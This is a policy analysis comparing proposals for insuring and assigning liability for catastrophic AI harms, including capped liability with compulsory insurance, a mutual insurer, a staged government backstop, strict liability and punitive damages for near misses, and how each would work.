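A project that receives $5 million from one developer gets no matching money, while a project that receives $1 million from each of five developers gets another $20 million from the fees, for a total of $25 million. The formula favors research that several companies find useful and that each might otherwise leave the others to fund. But a small group of developers could easily agree to back each other's favorite projects to collect the matching money.

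Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Private evaluators can't run those tests.

The CSIS study recommends preparing a government backstop but delaying it until there is better evidence. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents, while state insurance regulators identified which losses businesses couldn't insure. Congress could then decide how much protection to provide beyond what the industry funds itself. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organizations, paid for the study, which also recommends licensing them. A Fathom employee co-wrote the July industry report.

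CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. The government may spend no cash in that case, but a free guarantee would still be valuable to a developer and may make the developer less careful. The Bureau of the Budget raised a similar objection to free nuclear indemnities in the 1950s.

### Unlimited liability instead

The Future of Life Institute proposes making developers strictly liable without capping victims' damages. Its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, applies when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill's only dollar limit is $5 million per violation on civil penalties sought by the state's attorney general, and it doesn't apply if critical infrastructure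 is affected.

The bill also covers developers that build on one another's work. Suppose one frontier developer releases a model for anyone to download, another retrains it, and the new version causes a catastrophe. Victims could collect the full amount from either company, which could then seek a share from the other. The first developer would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

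This would make it much easier for victims to win, but it wouldn't ensure that the developer could pay. According to the bill's summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), one failure could do more harm than any insurer could cover. Yet the bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance or contribute to a fund. In the $500 billion example, victims would still be $263 billion short unless another developer was also liable.

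Gabriel Weil, of the University of Houston Law Center and the Institute for Law & AI, would instead have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he points out that a company whose model killed a million people would be bankrupt, so the law couldn't punish it further for killing more.

For example, suppose a model causes $10 million in harm, and a court finds that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. A developer with $237 billion would have left $763 billion of that unpaid. The court could divide the unpaid amount by 10,000 and add the result, about $76 million, to the $10 million as punitive damages. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still had money.

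The calculation depends on a probability that a jury would find very hard to estimate. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout also objects that smaller accidents related to the worst risks may be hard to find. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, punitive damages come too late. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability can't by itself solve the problem of paying for safety research that benefits everyone.

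Strict liability could also make compensation more expensive. In an abstract on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that victims often already have health or other insurance, and that they also pay for the company's insurance through higher prices. This objection is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes, because many catastrophe victims wouldn't be the developer's customers.

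### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Compulsory insurance would do more for safety if insurers made developers more careful, but the record of cyber insurance is discouraging. According to CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked little about security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed customers for ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) suggests that making developers pay for all the harm they cause may not be the best way to promote safety.

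According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' worries about cyberattacks made multi-factor authentication common. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. An insurer can check for it with a questionnaire, but would need much more expertise to judge whether a model might escape its developer's control.

Trout wants a single insurer partly to avoid the competition that weakened cyber insurance. A developer couldn't switch to a less demanding insurer, and with only a few customers the insurer could inspect each one closely. A single insurer would address Schwarcz and Wolff's point about competition better than the problem of expertise. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that outsiders couldn't properly evaluate the leading models, partly because developers restricted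 access to some of them. A mutual could draw on its members' experts, but they would be judging their own employers or their employers' competitors.

### What counts as one accident

A nuclear accident happens at a licensed plant in a known location. CSIS points out that AI models are part of millions of business processes, so one defect could cause losses in thousands of places under many different regulators. For example, a faulty update that cost 10,000 businesses $5 million each would cause $50 billion in total losses, but no single business would lose close to $1 billion.

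Whether a backstop pays may depend on whether the law treats scattered harm as one event or 10,000. The Future of Life Institute's bill adds up the harm from one developer's models over any 12 months, which would capture slow or scattered damage. CSIS would have Congress define the type of model failure and the minimum total loss in advance, and name an official to certify that an event qualifies. For terrorism insurance, that official is the treasury secretary. An official might be reluctant to certify an event if doing so committed the government to paying billions of dollars.

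Unclear definitions can cause years of litigation. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

Even a clear total wouldn't show who was responsible, because some of the 10,000 businesses might have ignored the developer's warnings or given the model too much control. Trout and colleagues recommend keeping technical logs so that investigators can separate a model's failure from a customer's mistake. They also note that if victims could sue only the developer, the developer could still be allowed to recover money from a careless customer.

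Trout's 2024 plan covers harm to third parties. It might not help the 10,000 businesses if they were the developer's customers, whose contracts often limit what they can recover. Such a scheme could compensate people injured when a hospital's AI system failed but leave the hospital with most of its own losses.

### The conditions each proposal relies on

The table applies the five conditions to these proposals. Some conditions would have to exist beforehand, while the proposals themselves might create others.

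| Proposal | Conditions it assumes | Conditions it would help create |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's capped liability and compulsory insurance | Limited insurance, and enough knowledge of losses to choose a cap | Better loss estimates and some private oversight |
| Mutual insurer (Trout; Dattani) | An insurance shortage, and a regulator whose threats members believe | Better loss estimates and inspections by other developers |
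| Layered cover (Trout and colleagues) | An insurance shortage, and a public interest in keeping AI available | Disaster scenarios, and security and disclosure duties |
| Staged backstop (CSIS) | An insurance shortage, and a public interest in AI adoption | Loss data and licensed verifiers |
| Strict liability (Future of Life Institute) | None, although its supporters describe an insurance shortage | Higher expected claims |
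| Punitive damages for near misses (Weil) | Some estimate of the worst loss, made by a court | Higher expected claims |

None of these proposals assumes that claims are already large relative to developers' earnings. The last two would increase expected claims, but probably not enough to make a developer want to leave the business. In the earlier hypothetical, the full expected cost of a $1 trillion disaster would be only about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue.
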